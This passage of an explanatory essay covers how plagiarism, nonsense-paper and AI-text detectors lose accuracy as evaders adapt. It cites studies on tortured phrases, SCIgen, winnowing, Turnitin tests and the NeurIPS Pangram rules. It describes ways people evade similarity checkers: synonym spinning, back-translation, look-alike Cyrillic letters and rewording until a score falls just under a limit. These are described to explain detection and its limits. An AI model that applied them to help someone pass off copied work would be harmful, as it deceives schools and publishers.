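# What plagiarism and paper-mill detection teaches about detectors whose targets adapt

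## What makes detection hard when the other side adapts?

Plagiarism detection software looks for copied passages in student essays, theses and research papers. Universities and publishers have used it for about two decades. Over that time they have added tools to detect computer-generated nonsense papers, papers from paper mills (businesses that sell research papers or authorship on them) and, since 2023, text written by large language models such as ChatGPT. These tools work in quite different ways, but unlike software that reads handwriting, they all have to detect work by people who know about the software and gain something by getting past it.

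In February 2021 the journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems* published a paper on machine learning in logistics. Its related-work section seems to consist of other researchers' abstracts with the words swapped for synonyms. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) printed the passages next to their sources. "Random forest", a standard machine-learning method, became "arbitrary timberland", and CNN, which stood for convolutional neural network in the source, became Cable News Network. The numbers stayed the same, so an accuracy of 89.97% for the banking sector appears as 89.97 percent for "the financial area".

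If the author had pasted the abstracts in unchanged, a similarity checker would probably have found them. Checkers such as Turnitin and iThenticate compare a text with a store of earlier texts and report the runs of words they share. Synonyms break up those runs, but they also create odd phrases that can be searched for, because nobody in the field writes "arbitrary timberland". Cabanac and colleagues searched the literature for 30 of these phrases, which they called tortured phrases, and this journal ranked first. They could reproduce the phrases by feeding the normal terms to Spinbot, a free tool that replaces words with synonyms, though they said this particular passage might have come from machine translation into another language and back. PubPeer's page for *New technology application in logistics industry based on machine learning* now marks the paper as retracted. Cabanac and colleagues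 expected screening to help for a while, but feared that it was "likely to provoke an arms race".

### The terms, worked through on 1,000 essays

A detector is software that gives a text a score or verdict on whether someone copied it, generated it by machine or bought it. An evader is a person or business that changes a text, or the way of producing it, so that a detector misses it. The threshold is the score above which a detector flags a text.

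Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 break its rules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending essays | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent essays | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked texts that offend, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The detection rate is the share of offending texts that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of innocent texts that it flags, here 9 out of 900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that offend, here 90 out of 99, or about 91%.

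About 9% of the accusations in the table are wrong, even though the detector's false positive rate is only 1%. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays had broken the rules, the same detector would have caught 18 of them and flagged about ten innocent ones, so more than a third of its flags would have been wrong. Raising the threshold spares some innocent writers but lets more offenders through.

A detection regime is a detector together with the rules on who gets checked, what a flag leads to and who reviews it. The rules can matter as much as the software. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the regime used in one track of a leading AI conference in unusual detail. The track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves, and the organizers checked submissions with Pangram, a commercial detector that infers from the text alone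 whether a language model wrote it. Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates as more than 75% likely to be AI text. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged.

On the default settings, 42.7% of submissions scored 90% or more. The organizers worried that the software might flag a large window over a small amount of AI text, so they reran the same papers with windows of about 100 words, and the share fell to 12.7%. But the smaller windows also made the software less reliable at detecting papers that ChatGPT had written outright. All ten such papers scored 100% on the default settings, while only seven reached even 90% with the smaller windows.

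Under the rules, a score of at least 90% meant rejection without appeal. So did a score of at least 80% if, for instance, one of the authors had another rejected submission, and a score of at least 50% if the author had denied using AI or omitted the declaration. These rules eliminated 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total. Another 123, scoring between 80% and 90%, could still get through if their authors produced a version history. Whether a submission scoring 55% was rejected under these rules therefore depended on its author's declaration.

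### Three kinds of evidence

Detectors look for a match with existing work, a trace of how the work was produced, or a mark planted in it. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides methods for detecting AI text in much the same way.

A match is a passage that also appears in a known earlier source. Whoever owns the collection of earlier texts controls what the checker can find, and the evader controls the wording. Matches are especially valuable because anyone can inspect them. In its 2026 guidance to teachers, the University of Kentucky contrasts similarity checkers, which can point to another document, with AI-text detectors, which can offer only an estimate. Matching could also work for AI text if the companies that run the models kept a record of all their output, but Dathathri and colleagues note that this takes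 a great deal of coordination and raises privacy concerns.

A trace, or fingerprint, is something that a way of producing text leaves behind unintentionally. "Arbitrary timberland" is a trace of a spinner's crude thesaurus, and the frequent use of certain words is a trace of a language model. Defenders don't control traces, which can vanish when the toolmaker improves the tool or the evader switches to a different one. Dathathri and colleagues note that classifiers for AI text depend on differences between human and machine writing that may shrink as models improve, so someone has to keep retraining the classifiers.

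The main example of a deliberately planted mark is the watermark, a statistical pattern that a model's operator puts into its output. The operator uses a secret key to slightly bias the model's choice of words, and can later test a text for that bias with the same key. Because the operator controls the watermark, a university can rely on it only if the operator cooperates. Students can also use a model with no watermark, or rewrite the output. Teachers can plant their own marks by hiding instructions in an assignment so that a chatbot's answer is recognizable. The University of Kentucky strongly discourages this, saying that it turns teachers and students into adversaries.

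### Adaptation and ordinary drift

Accuracy figures for detectors usually come from a test set, a fixed collection of texts whose origin the testers know. Detectors tend to be less accurate on other texts, even when nobody is trying to evade them. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports detectors that performed close to the state of the art on the collection they had trained on, but substantially worse on other kinds of text or text from other generators.

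Detectors are usually tested on texts whose writers had no reason to hide from them. Once a university starts punishing people for what a detector flags, some of those caught change their method, and so do others who hear about it. A business that sells essays can run them through the detector before delivery. The detector is then scoring texts that its own use has changed, and the old test set contains none of them. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models such responses as moves in a game between the classifier's designer and the people being classified.

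Machine-learning researchers call any change over time in the data a classifier receives "concept drift". Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, describe a special kind, adversarial drift, in which only the offending examples change, the way they change depends on the classifier in use, and the change is meant to defeat that classifier. Standard methods for coping with drift fail here because they assume that the change has nothing to do with the classifier. In the worst case the paper describes, evaders learn enough to imitate innocent examples almost perfectly. Retraining on the same features then does no good, because those features no longer separate the two groups. Sethi and Kantardzic would rather make evasion slightly easier than risk this outcome.

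The experiments used cybersecurity data, and their first condition seems too simple for writing, because honest students who fear being wrongly flagged also have reason to change how they write.

Ordinary drift is change that would have happened without the detector. Spam filters faced both drift and deliberate adaptation early on. Fawcett noted in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) that spam changes because new products and scams come into fashion and, separately, because spammers are fighting the filters.

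New language models are the obvious source of ordinary drift in AI text, and they can reduce detection as much as any evader can. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, took 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT and had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. They trained detectors to tell the rewrites from the originals at a false positive rate of 1%, then tested detectors trained only on a company's earlier models on its next one. The detection rate stayed above 85% for 18 of 20 releases. It fell to 26.6% for GPT-5 and to 3.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, after exceeding 99% for Meta's previous release. These were also the two releases whose vocabulary had moved furthest from that of any earlier model by the same company.

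Human writing also changes over time. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) describes a simulation in which language models spread after 2010, so detectors could learn human style only from texts up to that year. Conventionally trained detectors then wrongly labeled later human writing as AI because human style had changed since 2010.

The remedy depends on whether detection fails because a new model has come out or because people are deliberately evading the detector. When Nakajima and Mizuno added the current model's rewrites to the training data, the median detection rate was 99.3%. A university or vendor can get such samples as soon as a model is released. Evaders don't hand over samples of their work, and they can adapt to the retrained detector as they did to the old one.

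When a telltale word becomes rarer, it is often hard to know whether writers are avoiding it or the models have changed. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named words that ChatGPT overuses. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" and "intricate" started to become rarer in abstracts on the preprint server arXiv almost immediately. They think writers had read about the words and were avoiding them. A new model, they argue, would have caused a later drop. "Significant", which ChatGPT also overuses but which had attracted less notice, kept rising. However, *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have also stopped using "delve" and "intricate". The early fall does look like adaptation, but word counts can't show how much of the later decline comes from writers and how much from models. They also can't distinguish people hiding their use of ChatGPT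 from people who had always liked "delve" and no longer dared to use it.

### How decay shows

Decay is the loss of a detection regime's usefulness over time. Its plainest form is a rise in misses, which is also the hardest for an institution to notice because a missed essay looks like an honest one. If a detector flags half as many essays as last year, students may be cheating less or hiding it better. Only a new test on texts of known origin can distinguish the two. Nakajima and Mizuno ran such a test on the version of Pangram that NeurIPS had used. It flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. An editor who relied on complaints from wrongly accused authors would have received almost none and learned nothing about the misses.

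As a detector decays, wrongful flags can also become a larger share of all flags. Successful evasion alone can cause this. If the 90 correct flags in the table shrink to 30, the nine wrongful ones make up almost a quarter of the total. Attempts to keep up can also cause it. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors side by side, one for each model version, and flagged an abstract if any detector did. This caught nearly every rewrite. Each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, but they erred on different ones, so together they flagged 11.9%. At those rates, the 1,000 essays above would get about 107 wrongful flags and about 99 correct ones.

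Finally, an institution may switch the detector off, as Washington State University did with Turnitin's AI detection in February 2026. The university had run 148,547 assessments through it in the fall of 2024, and *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (Davis, 2026) calculated that even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrongful flags. That estimate is a little high, since the rate applies only to innocent work. From 2023 to 2025, a third of the hearing-board cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accusation rested only on a detector. Davis also mentioned the "cat and mouse game" between detectors and the tools people use to fool them.

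A university's decision to turn off a detector is better evidence of how much it trusts the tool than of how accurate the tool is. According to Oregon State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled*, staff turned the feature off on September 13, 2023, after several months of use and testing, and reported false positives as the problem. Evasion may have played no part in the decision. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) gives unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English as reasons. Washington State kept Turnitin's plagiarism checker, and Oregon State kept its other Turnitin features.

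## What happened to similarity checkers when copiers began to paraphrase?

Similarity checkers such as the one Washington State kept are good at finding shared runs of words. Copiers got past them by paraphrasing so that no such runs remained.

### How text matching works

No program can compare an essay word by word with every page on the web. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), describe a shortcut that they used in MOSS, a service for finding copied programming assignments. The program first strips out whatever shouldn't affect a match, such as capitals, spaces and punctuation. It then cuts the rest into overlapping sequences of a fixed length. Schleimer and colleagues count in characters, but words are easier to follow. Take these two sentences:

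The city closed the old bridge after engineers found cracks in two of its supports. The repairs will take a year and cost twice what the council expected.

The first five-word sequence is "the city closed the old", the next is "city closed the old bridge", and so on. The 28 words give 24 sequences.

A fixed rule then turns each sequence into a number, called a hash. Identical sequences always get the same number and different ones almost never do, so the program can compare numbers instead of words. Storing all the numbers would take more space than the documents themselves, so the program keeps only some. It can't simply keep every fourth one, because an extra word at the start of a copy would change which numbers are kept, and the copy would no longer match.

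Schleimer and colleagues' program slides a window along the numbers and keeps the smallest in each window. In their example, the first window of four contains 77, 74, 42 and 17. The program keeps the 17, which is also the smallest number in the next two windows, so those windows add nothing. It keeps five of the example's seventeen numbers in total. The choice depends only on the numbers inside the window, so a long enough copied passage leads to the same choice wherever it appears. With five-word sequences and windows of four, the program is certain to catch any shared run of eight words, and it ignores runs shorter than five.

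Finally, the program searches an index of earlier documents for the numbers it has kept, marks the passages that match and reports the percentage of the text they cover. If the two sentences above were the only matching text in a 280-word essay, the similarity would be 10%.

Now suppose the student changes five words:

> The city closed the *aging* bridge after engineers found *fractures* in two of its *pillars*. The repairs will *last* a year and cost *double* what the council expected.

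Anyone who saw both versions would recognize the copy, since 23 of the 28 words are the same and in the same order. But each new word changes every sequence that contains it, and the five new words together change all 24 sequences, so the similarity drops to zero.

A checker could use shorter sequences. With three words instead of five, 11 of 26 sequences still match after the changes. But these include "a year and" and "two of its", which appear in many essays that aren't plagiarized. Schleimer and colleagues recommend sequences just long enough to exclude common idioms.

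They found that MOSS apparently produced no false positives, and they traced the few reported misses to bugs or user error. But they counted as a miss only a shared string that the program had overlooked, so copying that left no shared string was not counted.

### How copiers responded, and what it cost the checkers

The simplest way to disguise copied text is to swap some of its words. Text spinners automate this, though they leave odd phrases behind. Translating a passage into another language and back also changes the wording, and a student can instead translate a foreign source. Other copiers disguise the characters, such as by using look-alike letters from another alphabet, so that the text looks ordinary to a human reader but doesn't register as ordinary text in the software. This is risky because Cyrillic letters inside English words are easy to search for and hard to explain.

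When a journal sets a limit on the similarity percentage, an author who can run the same checker before submitting can reword highlighted passages until the score is just under the limit, and leave the rest of the copied text as it is. It's hard to know how often this happens, because the editor sees only the final version, and an honest paper with a lot of standard wording in its methods section can get the same score.

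PAN, a series of text analysis competitions, began testing detectors on disguised copying early on. *Overview of the 2nd International Competition on Plagiarism Detection* (Potthast, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2010) evaluated 18 detectors and examined the degree of disguise, among other factors. *Plagiarism meets Paraphrasing* later classified some of that year's test passages by type of rewording and reported that even the best detectors of the time had difficulty with paraphrase.

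The organizers also found a good way to measure decay. For three years, they had asked teams to submit their software instead of their results, which made it possible to compare detectors across years (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2014, *Overview of the 6th International Competition on Plagiarism Detection*).

The most thorough independent test of commercial checkers is by Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*. They contacted 63 vendors and ended up testing 15 systems in eight languages, mostly between November 2018 and May 2019. For each language they took material from Wikipedia and other sources and prepared it in several ways: pasted unchanged, with synonyms put in by hand, and fully paraphrased by hand. Team members then read the checkers' reports and scored them from 0 (one sentence found, or less) to 5 (all or almost all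 of the copying found). These are the average scores of five checkers on the Wikipedia material:

| Checker | Pasted | Synonyms | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urkund | 5.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Turnitin | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| PlagiarismCheck.org | 4.5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Unicheck | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Viper | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

Synonyms lowered the better checkers' scores less than the bridge example might suggest. Perhaps the testers left longer stretches of text unchanged, or these checkers tolerate an occasional changed word. Full paraphrase lowered scores more. Turnitin scored 2, which means it found half of the copying or less, and no checker reached 3.

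Nearly all the checkers failed on translated text. Fourteen of the 15 scored 0.5 or less, and most of the matches they did find were in the bibliography, where entries look the same in any language. Foltýnek and colleagues advise teachers to look closely at bibliography matches, which some checkers leave out by default.

Even undisguised copying can escape a checker that doesn't hold the source. Turnitin scored 2.8 instead of 4.9 when the pasted text came from all kinds of sources, and none of the 15 checkers found a Slovak paper from an open-access journal. But the testers left out paywalled papers after a competitor complained that only Turnitin had access to publishers' databases. The scores therefore probably understate how much copying from journals Turnitin could find. Several vendors also said they had since improved their tools.

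Foltýnek and colleagues cite a 2006 test by Maurer, Kappe and Zaka, which had already found that three checkers missed paraphrase and translation. Paraphrasing takes less work now than it did in 2019, because a language model can reword in seconds the kind of text that the testers reworded by hand.

### Matching by meaning

Defenders responded by comparing meanings instead of words. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The checker then searches its stored texts for the closest lists. The two versions of the bridge story would have similar lists even though they share no five-word sequence. But a report on the same closure by a journalist who had never seen the original would also have similar lists.

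One checker in the 2020 test, Akademia, already analyzed meaning. Its score fell only from 2.1 on pasted text to 1.1 on translated text, while Turnitin's fell from 2.8 to 0.3. But Akademia had a much smaller database of sources, so it found less of the pasted text.

PAN brought its plagiarism competition back in 2025 after a ten-year gap, this time with passages that language models had reworded. According to *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025), simple matching by meaning reached a detection rate of up to 80%, but about half of the passages it flagged were innocent. Most of the methods also did much worse on the test texts from 2015. A method that detects newer disguises may therefore miss older ones, which copiers can still use.

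The organizers decided that the 2025 task was too unlike real plagiarism. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) describes a harder version, in which one paragraph may merge several sources or one source may span several paragraphs. The main goal is now to find the source, because the exact borders of a copied passage mean little once someone has thoroughly reworded it.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 26 submissions from six teams, which did significantly better than the three baseline methods. The test texts imitate a cheat who wants a paper with as little effort as possible, and a cheat who puts in more effort may be harder to catch.

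Maiti, Panth and Satapathy (2025), in *Semantic Reconstruction of Adversarial Plagiarism*, tried to recover the original wording behind a spinner's substitutions. Their program flags phrases to which a model trained on scientific papers assigns a very low probability, looks for the paper closest in meaning, and picks out the phrase that the odd one probably replaced. If no sentence in that paper is similar enough, it names no original. On 300 pairs of sentences, it restored the right term in 23.67% of cases, whereas a model guessing without a source restored none. This is progress, but the test supplied the correct source each time, and a program that first had to find the source among millions of papers would presumably do worse.

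### What a match can prove

The main advantage of matching is still that anyone can inspect the source. A student accused of copying can read the two passages side by side and point out that both quote the same law, or that the supposed source is the student's own earlier draft. This advantage is weaker for matches by meaning. Thirty identical words in a row need an explanation, but two sentences that make the same point in different words may be unrelated.

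It also depends on the checker's report. Foltýnek and colleagues found that only four of the 15 systems showed the passages side by side online, and only Urkund did so in the downloadable version. Members of a disciplinary committee may have only the downloadable version. The testers also asked vendors to give a source's exact address instead of just labeling it "Internet source".

The similarity percentage is much weaker evidence than the matches behind it. A high percentage can come from correctly quoted material or from stock phrases of the field. An essay that quotes a long poem to discuss it may well score 30%. A low percentage doesn't show that the writer was honest either, since the checker may lack the source or the copier may have paraphrased it. The percentage also depends on the length of the work. One stolen page makes up 10% of a ten-page essay but only 1% of a 100-page thesis.

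Foltýnek and colleagues conclude that nobody should decide a case on the percentage, and that an experienced person has to inspect the matches. They would like vendors to replace the single number with measures such as the number of matching runs of words and the length of the longest one. An editor who enforces a fixed limit is relying on the part of the report that is the weakest evidence of plagiarism and the easiest for authors to manipulate.

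### Why British universities began leaving Turnitin

In 2026 several British universities decided to stop using Turnitin after the company proposed changing its user agreement so that it could use student submissions to improve or develop AI tools. *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash* (Carrillo, 2026) cites an estimate that 98% of UK universities use Turnitin. After protests, the company postponed the changes until at least September 1, 2027.

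That didn't satisfy the University of Southampton, whose staff notice *Turnitin* explains that the company still intends to return to the plan. Southampton won't renew its contract beyond the 2026–27 academic year, and has told staff not to use Turnitin for courses starting on or after September 14, 2026. Staff are to use SafeAssign instead, so the university will keep checking for similarity with a different supplier.

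*More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026) reports that Newcastle is leaving Turnitin at the end of the same academic year and also objects to the possible use of its data for AI. *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that UCL is taking the smaller step of phasing out Feedback Studio, the Turnitin product it uses for submitting and marking work, and that it too blames the proposed agreement.

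Westminster will stop using Turnitin in July 2027. In the statement that Luckhurst quotes, it didn't mention data. It said that having several submission systems confused students, and that the plagiarism checker was "largely ineffective against the most significant current integrity risk", meaning students who have AI produce their work. That complaint is about what the checker covers, though it is the closest any of the four came to criticizing the matching itself. An essay that a model has just written may have no source to match, so a checker that reports nothing is working as designed.

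Turnitin told Luckhurst that it uses student work to train only a classifier that identifies likely AI text, not a generative model. In *Turnitin chief* (Luckhurst, 2026), the company's chief executive, Chris Caren, admits that it communicated the changes badly, but says that some of the departing universities are short of money and are using the changes as an excuse not to renew. Caren has an obvious interest in this account, although experts in Luckhurst's earlier article also asked whether the checker was still worth its price.

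None of the four universities cited a test showing that Turnitin had become worse at finding copied text. The dispute over data could still affect what checkers find, because they rely on stored student work. Foltýnek and colleagues note that Turnitin compares each text with every assignment ever submitted to it, so it can catch an essay that one student passed to another. A university that changes supplier searches a different database, and an old essay that only Turnitin holds will no longer produce a match.

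## Why did computer-generated nonsense papers stay in print after they could be detected?

Plagiarists disguised their text because universities and journals were checking for copying. Many publishers didn't check for nonsense, so people who submitted it could keep using the same free program for more than a decade.

Graduate students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates meaningless computer-science papers, in 2005. They wanted to prove that some conferences would accept such papers and "to maximize amusement". A conference accepted one the same year. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy wrote in *Algorithmic Detection of Computer Generated Text* (2010) that the program's output is practically indistinguishable from real papers until someone who knows the field tries to understand it.

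SCIgen could also raise a researcher's standing. In April 2010 Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, used it to generate 102 papers by an invented author, Ike Antkare. After Labbé got them into Google Scholar, Antkare ranked as the world's 21st most highly cited scientist.

### How SCIgen fills in a paper

SCIgen works from a grammar, a fixed set of rules for replacing placeholders with words. Nguyen and Labbé (2017) print some of the rules in *Detecting Automatically Generated Sentences with Grammatical Structure Similarity*. One produces "The implications of [adjective] [noun] have been far-reaching and pervasive", and the program picks the two missing words at random from lists. Other placeholders lead to further rules. "A novel [system] for the [activity]" can become "a novel system for the [action] of [thing]", and then "a novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches".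 The program builds the whole paper this way, from title to bibliography, and adds random graphs.

A grammar can make many sentences out of few words. Labbé, Labbé and Portet demonstrate this in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature* with an imitation of Churchill. The rule "We shall [verb] in the [place]", with six verbs and six places, gives 36 clauses, such as "we shall dance in the oceans", from only 16 different words.

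SCIgen's lists are much longer, but its papers still repeat words more than papers written by people. Labbé and colleagues counted an average of 1,539 different words per 10,000 in SCIgen's papers, and 2,178 in papers by computer scientists. SCIgen's sentences were also shorter and varied less in length.

### Measuring the distance

Detecting such papers was never very hard. Lavoie and Krishnamoorthy noted in 2010 that a program could pick them out almost trivially by their formatting quirks, though it would then be of little use against anything else. Labbé's method, which he and Dominique Labbé published in *Duplicate and fake publications in the scientific literature* (2012), compares the words. For two texts of equal length, the distance is:

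(sum, over all words, of the difference between the two counts) ÷ (total length of both texts)

If the lengths differ, the program first scales down the counts of the longer text. A distance of 0 means both texts use the same words equally often, and 1 means they share no words. "A novel system for the analysis of gigabit switches" and "a novel framework for the development of scatter/gather I/O", another SCIgen phrase, have nine words each and share five. The other eight of the 18 words appear in only one phrase, so the distance is 8 ÷ 18, or 0.44. In practice the program compares whole papers.

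Labbé's 2024 slides, *Détection d'articles scientifiques générés automatiquement*, describe a program that measures a paper's distance from every known SCIgen paper. If the smallest distance is below a threshold, the program flags the paper as suspected SCIgen output. The slides give the risk as below 1 in 100,000, presumably meaning the risk of flagging a genuine paper.

Even at that false-positive rate, the detector would flag about ten genuine papers for every 75 fakes, because SCIgen papers are so rare (75 per million in computing, by a later estimate). But an editor can settle those cases by reading a page or two.

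In a small test with 12 SCIgen papers and 12 by computer scientists, Labbé and colleagues found an average distance of 0.62 between the two groups, clearly more than is usual between human authors in the same field. The SCIgen papers resembled each other so closely that they seemed to be the work of a single author who always wrote about the same thing.

The test also included a different kind of generator, one that had learned word sequences from Barack Obama's State of the Union addresses. Its output was obvious gibberish, but Labbé's method grouped it with the real speeches because the vocabulary was the same. The method could recognize SCIgen's word lists, but it could not tell whether a text made sense.

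### What the publishers did

Shortly before the 2012 study came out, Labbé reported 85 fake papers to IEEE, a large engineering society that publishes conference papers. He reported another batch in December 2013. According to Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers*, IEEE and the publisher Springer were removing more than 120 SCIgen papers in February 2014, most of them published by IEEE.

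IEEE said it had acted immediately on the first report and refined its processes. However, one of the papers it removed came from a 2013 conference in Chengdu, so that paper got in after the first report. The aim stated in its abstract was to disprove "that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". According to the conference's website, all manuscripts were "reviewed for merits and contents".

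It was often unclear who had submitted the papers. One named author said he learned of his paper only when the conference organizers contacted his university. Another said his was a deliberate test of the conference. One conference named an editor as its program chair, but he said he had never done the job.

Springer funded Tien Nguyen, a doctoral student in Labbé's group, who developed a detector called SciDetect. It compares manuscripts with a collection of known fakes and covers SCIgen and similar programs, such as Mathgen for mathematics and Physgen for physics. In March 2015 Springer announced in *Springer and Université Joseph Fourier release SciDetect to discover fake scientific papers* (2015) that it was using the software on its own papers and offering it free to anyone else, so publishers could hardly blame a lack of software after that.

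### How many were left

Labbé couldn't automatically download every paper from the subscription databases, so he didn't know how many nonsense papers he had missed. In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, Cabanac and Labbé (2021) instead used an academic search engine that covers the full text of papers. This let them search for phrases from SCIgen's grammar, such as "though many skeptics said it couldn't be done", without downloading the papers.

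Cabanac and Labbé's search had a precision of 83.6%, so about one in six of the papers it flagged was a false positive. They identified 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated a rate of 75 per million papers in computing. In their study of tortured phrases, Cabanac and colleagues cite an estimate of 4.29 per million for all fields together. Both rates are low, but they are probably somewhat underestimated, because precision doesn't measure how many papers a search misses.

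Publishers had formally retracted 12 of the 243 papers and silently removed 34. They were still offering the other 197, some of them for sale, without warning readers.

The finding that publishers had dealt with only 19% of the papers makes publishers look slightly worse than they were. They had withdrawn more than 120 SCIgen papers in 2014, but only 46 of the 243 papers counted had been retracted or removed, so most of the earlier withdrawals can't be in the count. Many of those papers had probably disappeared from the search engine too. The remaining 197 are still embarrassing, since they were in print seven years after the scandal.

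Removing papers without explanation also leaves a poor record. In 2014 IEEE gave no reason on its pages for the removed papers, so a reader who had cited one couldn't find out what was wrong with it.

The phrase search now runs regularly as part of the Problematic Paper Screener, a public website that flags suspect papers. Its counts for October 2021 were 264 SCIgen papers, 11 from Mathgen and four from a program that writes grant proposals (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2022, *The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*).

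The screener's public list, *Fingerprints used to Screen the Scientific Literature*, now has 257 searches for SCIgen. The most productive, "this may or may not actually hold in reality", retrieves 109 papers. The jokes SCIgen's authors wrote into the program make excellent fingerprints because hardly anyone else would write them in a paper.

Mathgen papers are harder to search for because mathematicians also write "This is trivial" in real papers. The screener therefore looks for combinations of phrases, such as "This is trivial", "This is straightforward" and "This is simple" in the same paper. It needs 5,737 of these searches, and none retrieves more than 21 papers.

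### Partly generated papers and real references

Some authors used SCIgen for only part of a paper. Whole-document distance is bad at catching this because the genuine part dominates the word counts. Replacing a tenth of a genuine paper with SCIgen text can bring it at most 0.1 closer to any known fake, so a paper that started at the average human distance of 0.62 would still be at least 0.52 away.

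Springer had announced that SciDetect could tell whether "an entire document or its parts" were genuine. But two years later its developer, Labbé, wrote with Nguyen that all existing methods worked on whole documents and couldn't find a small amount of generated text in a genuine paper.

They proposed checking each sentence mainly by its grammatical structure. The two phrases about gigabit switches and scatter/gather I/O share only five of their nine words, but their structures are nearly the same. When a program draws each phrase as a tree of nouns, prepositions and so on, each tree has 19 nodes, and 17 of them match. The similarity is 2 × 17 ÷ (19 + 19), or 0.89. To avoid flagging a stock phrase that people also use, the detector averages a sentence's score with those of its neighbors.

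Trained on 160 generated papers, the detector found 81% of generated sentences and wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine ones. The genuine papers in the test averaged 192 sentences, so one or two wrongful flags per paper would be normal, and an editor would have to look for a cluster of flagged sentences.

Nguyen and Labbé also tested their detector against the most obvious way to evade it, which is to keep the grammar and change the vocabulary, as the physics version of SCIgen does. Given samples only from the original SCIgen, the detector still found about 80% of the physics sentences. They acknowledged that it would not work against a new generator of which they had no samples, or against one that worked differently, such as a neural network.

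The other change was to the bibliography. SCIgen makes up its references, and Cabanac and Labbé found papers in which someone had replaced them with genuine ones. This would defeat a detector that looks for invented references, and Nguyen and Labbé mention an early method that judged papers by their references. But whoever replaced them was probably trying to raise the citation counts of real researchers, which invented references can't do and which can be reason enough to publish a nonsense paper.

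### Weak detectors, missing checks or ignored flags?

Blind spots in Labbé's detector explain little of why the papers stayed in print. The blind spots were mainly partly generated papers and papers from unfamiliar generators. But Labbé said in 2014 that the fakes were "quite easy to spot", and the 2021 phrase search found hundreds with wording taken directly from the original grammar.

The evidence that publishers weren't checking is stronger. In February 2021 IOP Publishing was retracting five papers published in one of its conference series between 2018 and 2020, some generated by SCIgen and others by Mathgen. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracting five papers because of clear evidence that they were computer-generated* (2021) reports that IOP learned of them from an outside whistleblower. By then the detection program SciDetect had been free for almost six years. IOP said it was investigating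 why the conference hadn't noticed. One paper's title, "Newton Categories for a Solvable Element", might have made a mathematician suspicious even without software.

The preprint server arXiv is a useful comparison because it screens submissions automatically. Cabanac (2022), in *Decontamination of the scientific literature*, reports that arXiv had let in only one SCIgen paper, which is very few for such a large server. Screening may not be the only reason, since a preprint probably helps a career less than a conference paper and so attracts fewer cheats. Labbé's slides also point to a Mathgen text on arXiv, so screening doesn't catch everything.

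Publishers sometimes ignored flags or were slow to act on them. Cabanac's 2023 slides, *Signalement d'articles scientifiques non fiables par traque de marqueurs de Fake Science*, show that one publisher took more than 29 months to retract a Mathgen paper, from the report on March 3, 2021, to the retraction on August 17, 2023. But such delays don't seem to have been usual for papers that were complete nonsense. Cabanac says that publishers including IEEE, Springer and ACM retracted the SCIgen papers within a few months of the 2021 study. Papers that were only partly nonsense took longer, and some cases were still open.

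Most of the 197 papers therefore seem to have stayed in print because their publishers hadn't looked for them. Springer had been running SciDetect since 2015 but still had SCIgen papers to retract after the 2021 study, which suggests that checking new submissions isn't enough. Some of those papers may have slipped past the software, and others may have been older papers that it never checked. Publishers have since become more willing to look, and the screener's *Frequently Asked Questions* now lists IEEE, IOP, ACM and Springer Nature among its users.

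People who wanted to publish nonsense had little reason to write a better generator while the old one still worked. In 2021 an IEEE conference published a paper on computer memory that was partly gibberish and cited its own authors heavily. Retraction Watch's *These shit comments* (2021) reports that IEEE withdrew the paper without giving a specific reason and that one author denied using SCIgen. The abstract contains the sentence "The refinement of extreme programming is an unfortunate challenge." This fits the template "The [activity] is a [adjective] [problem]," which Labbé and colleagues list among SCIgen's standard opening sentences.

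## How long did tortured phrases and tell-tale words stay useful?

Text spinners got plagiarists past the similarity checkers but, like SCIgen, left behind phrases that made their papers easy to find.

### How a fixed term becomes a tortured phrase

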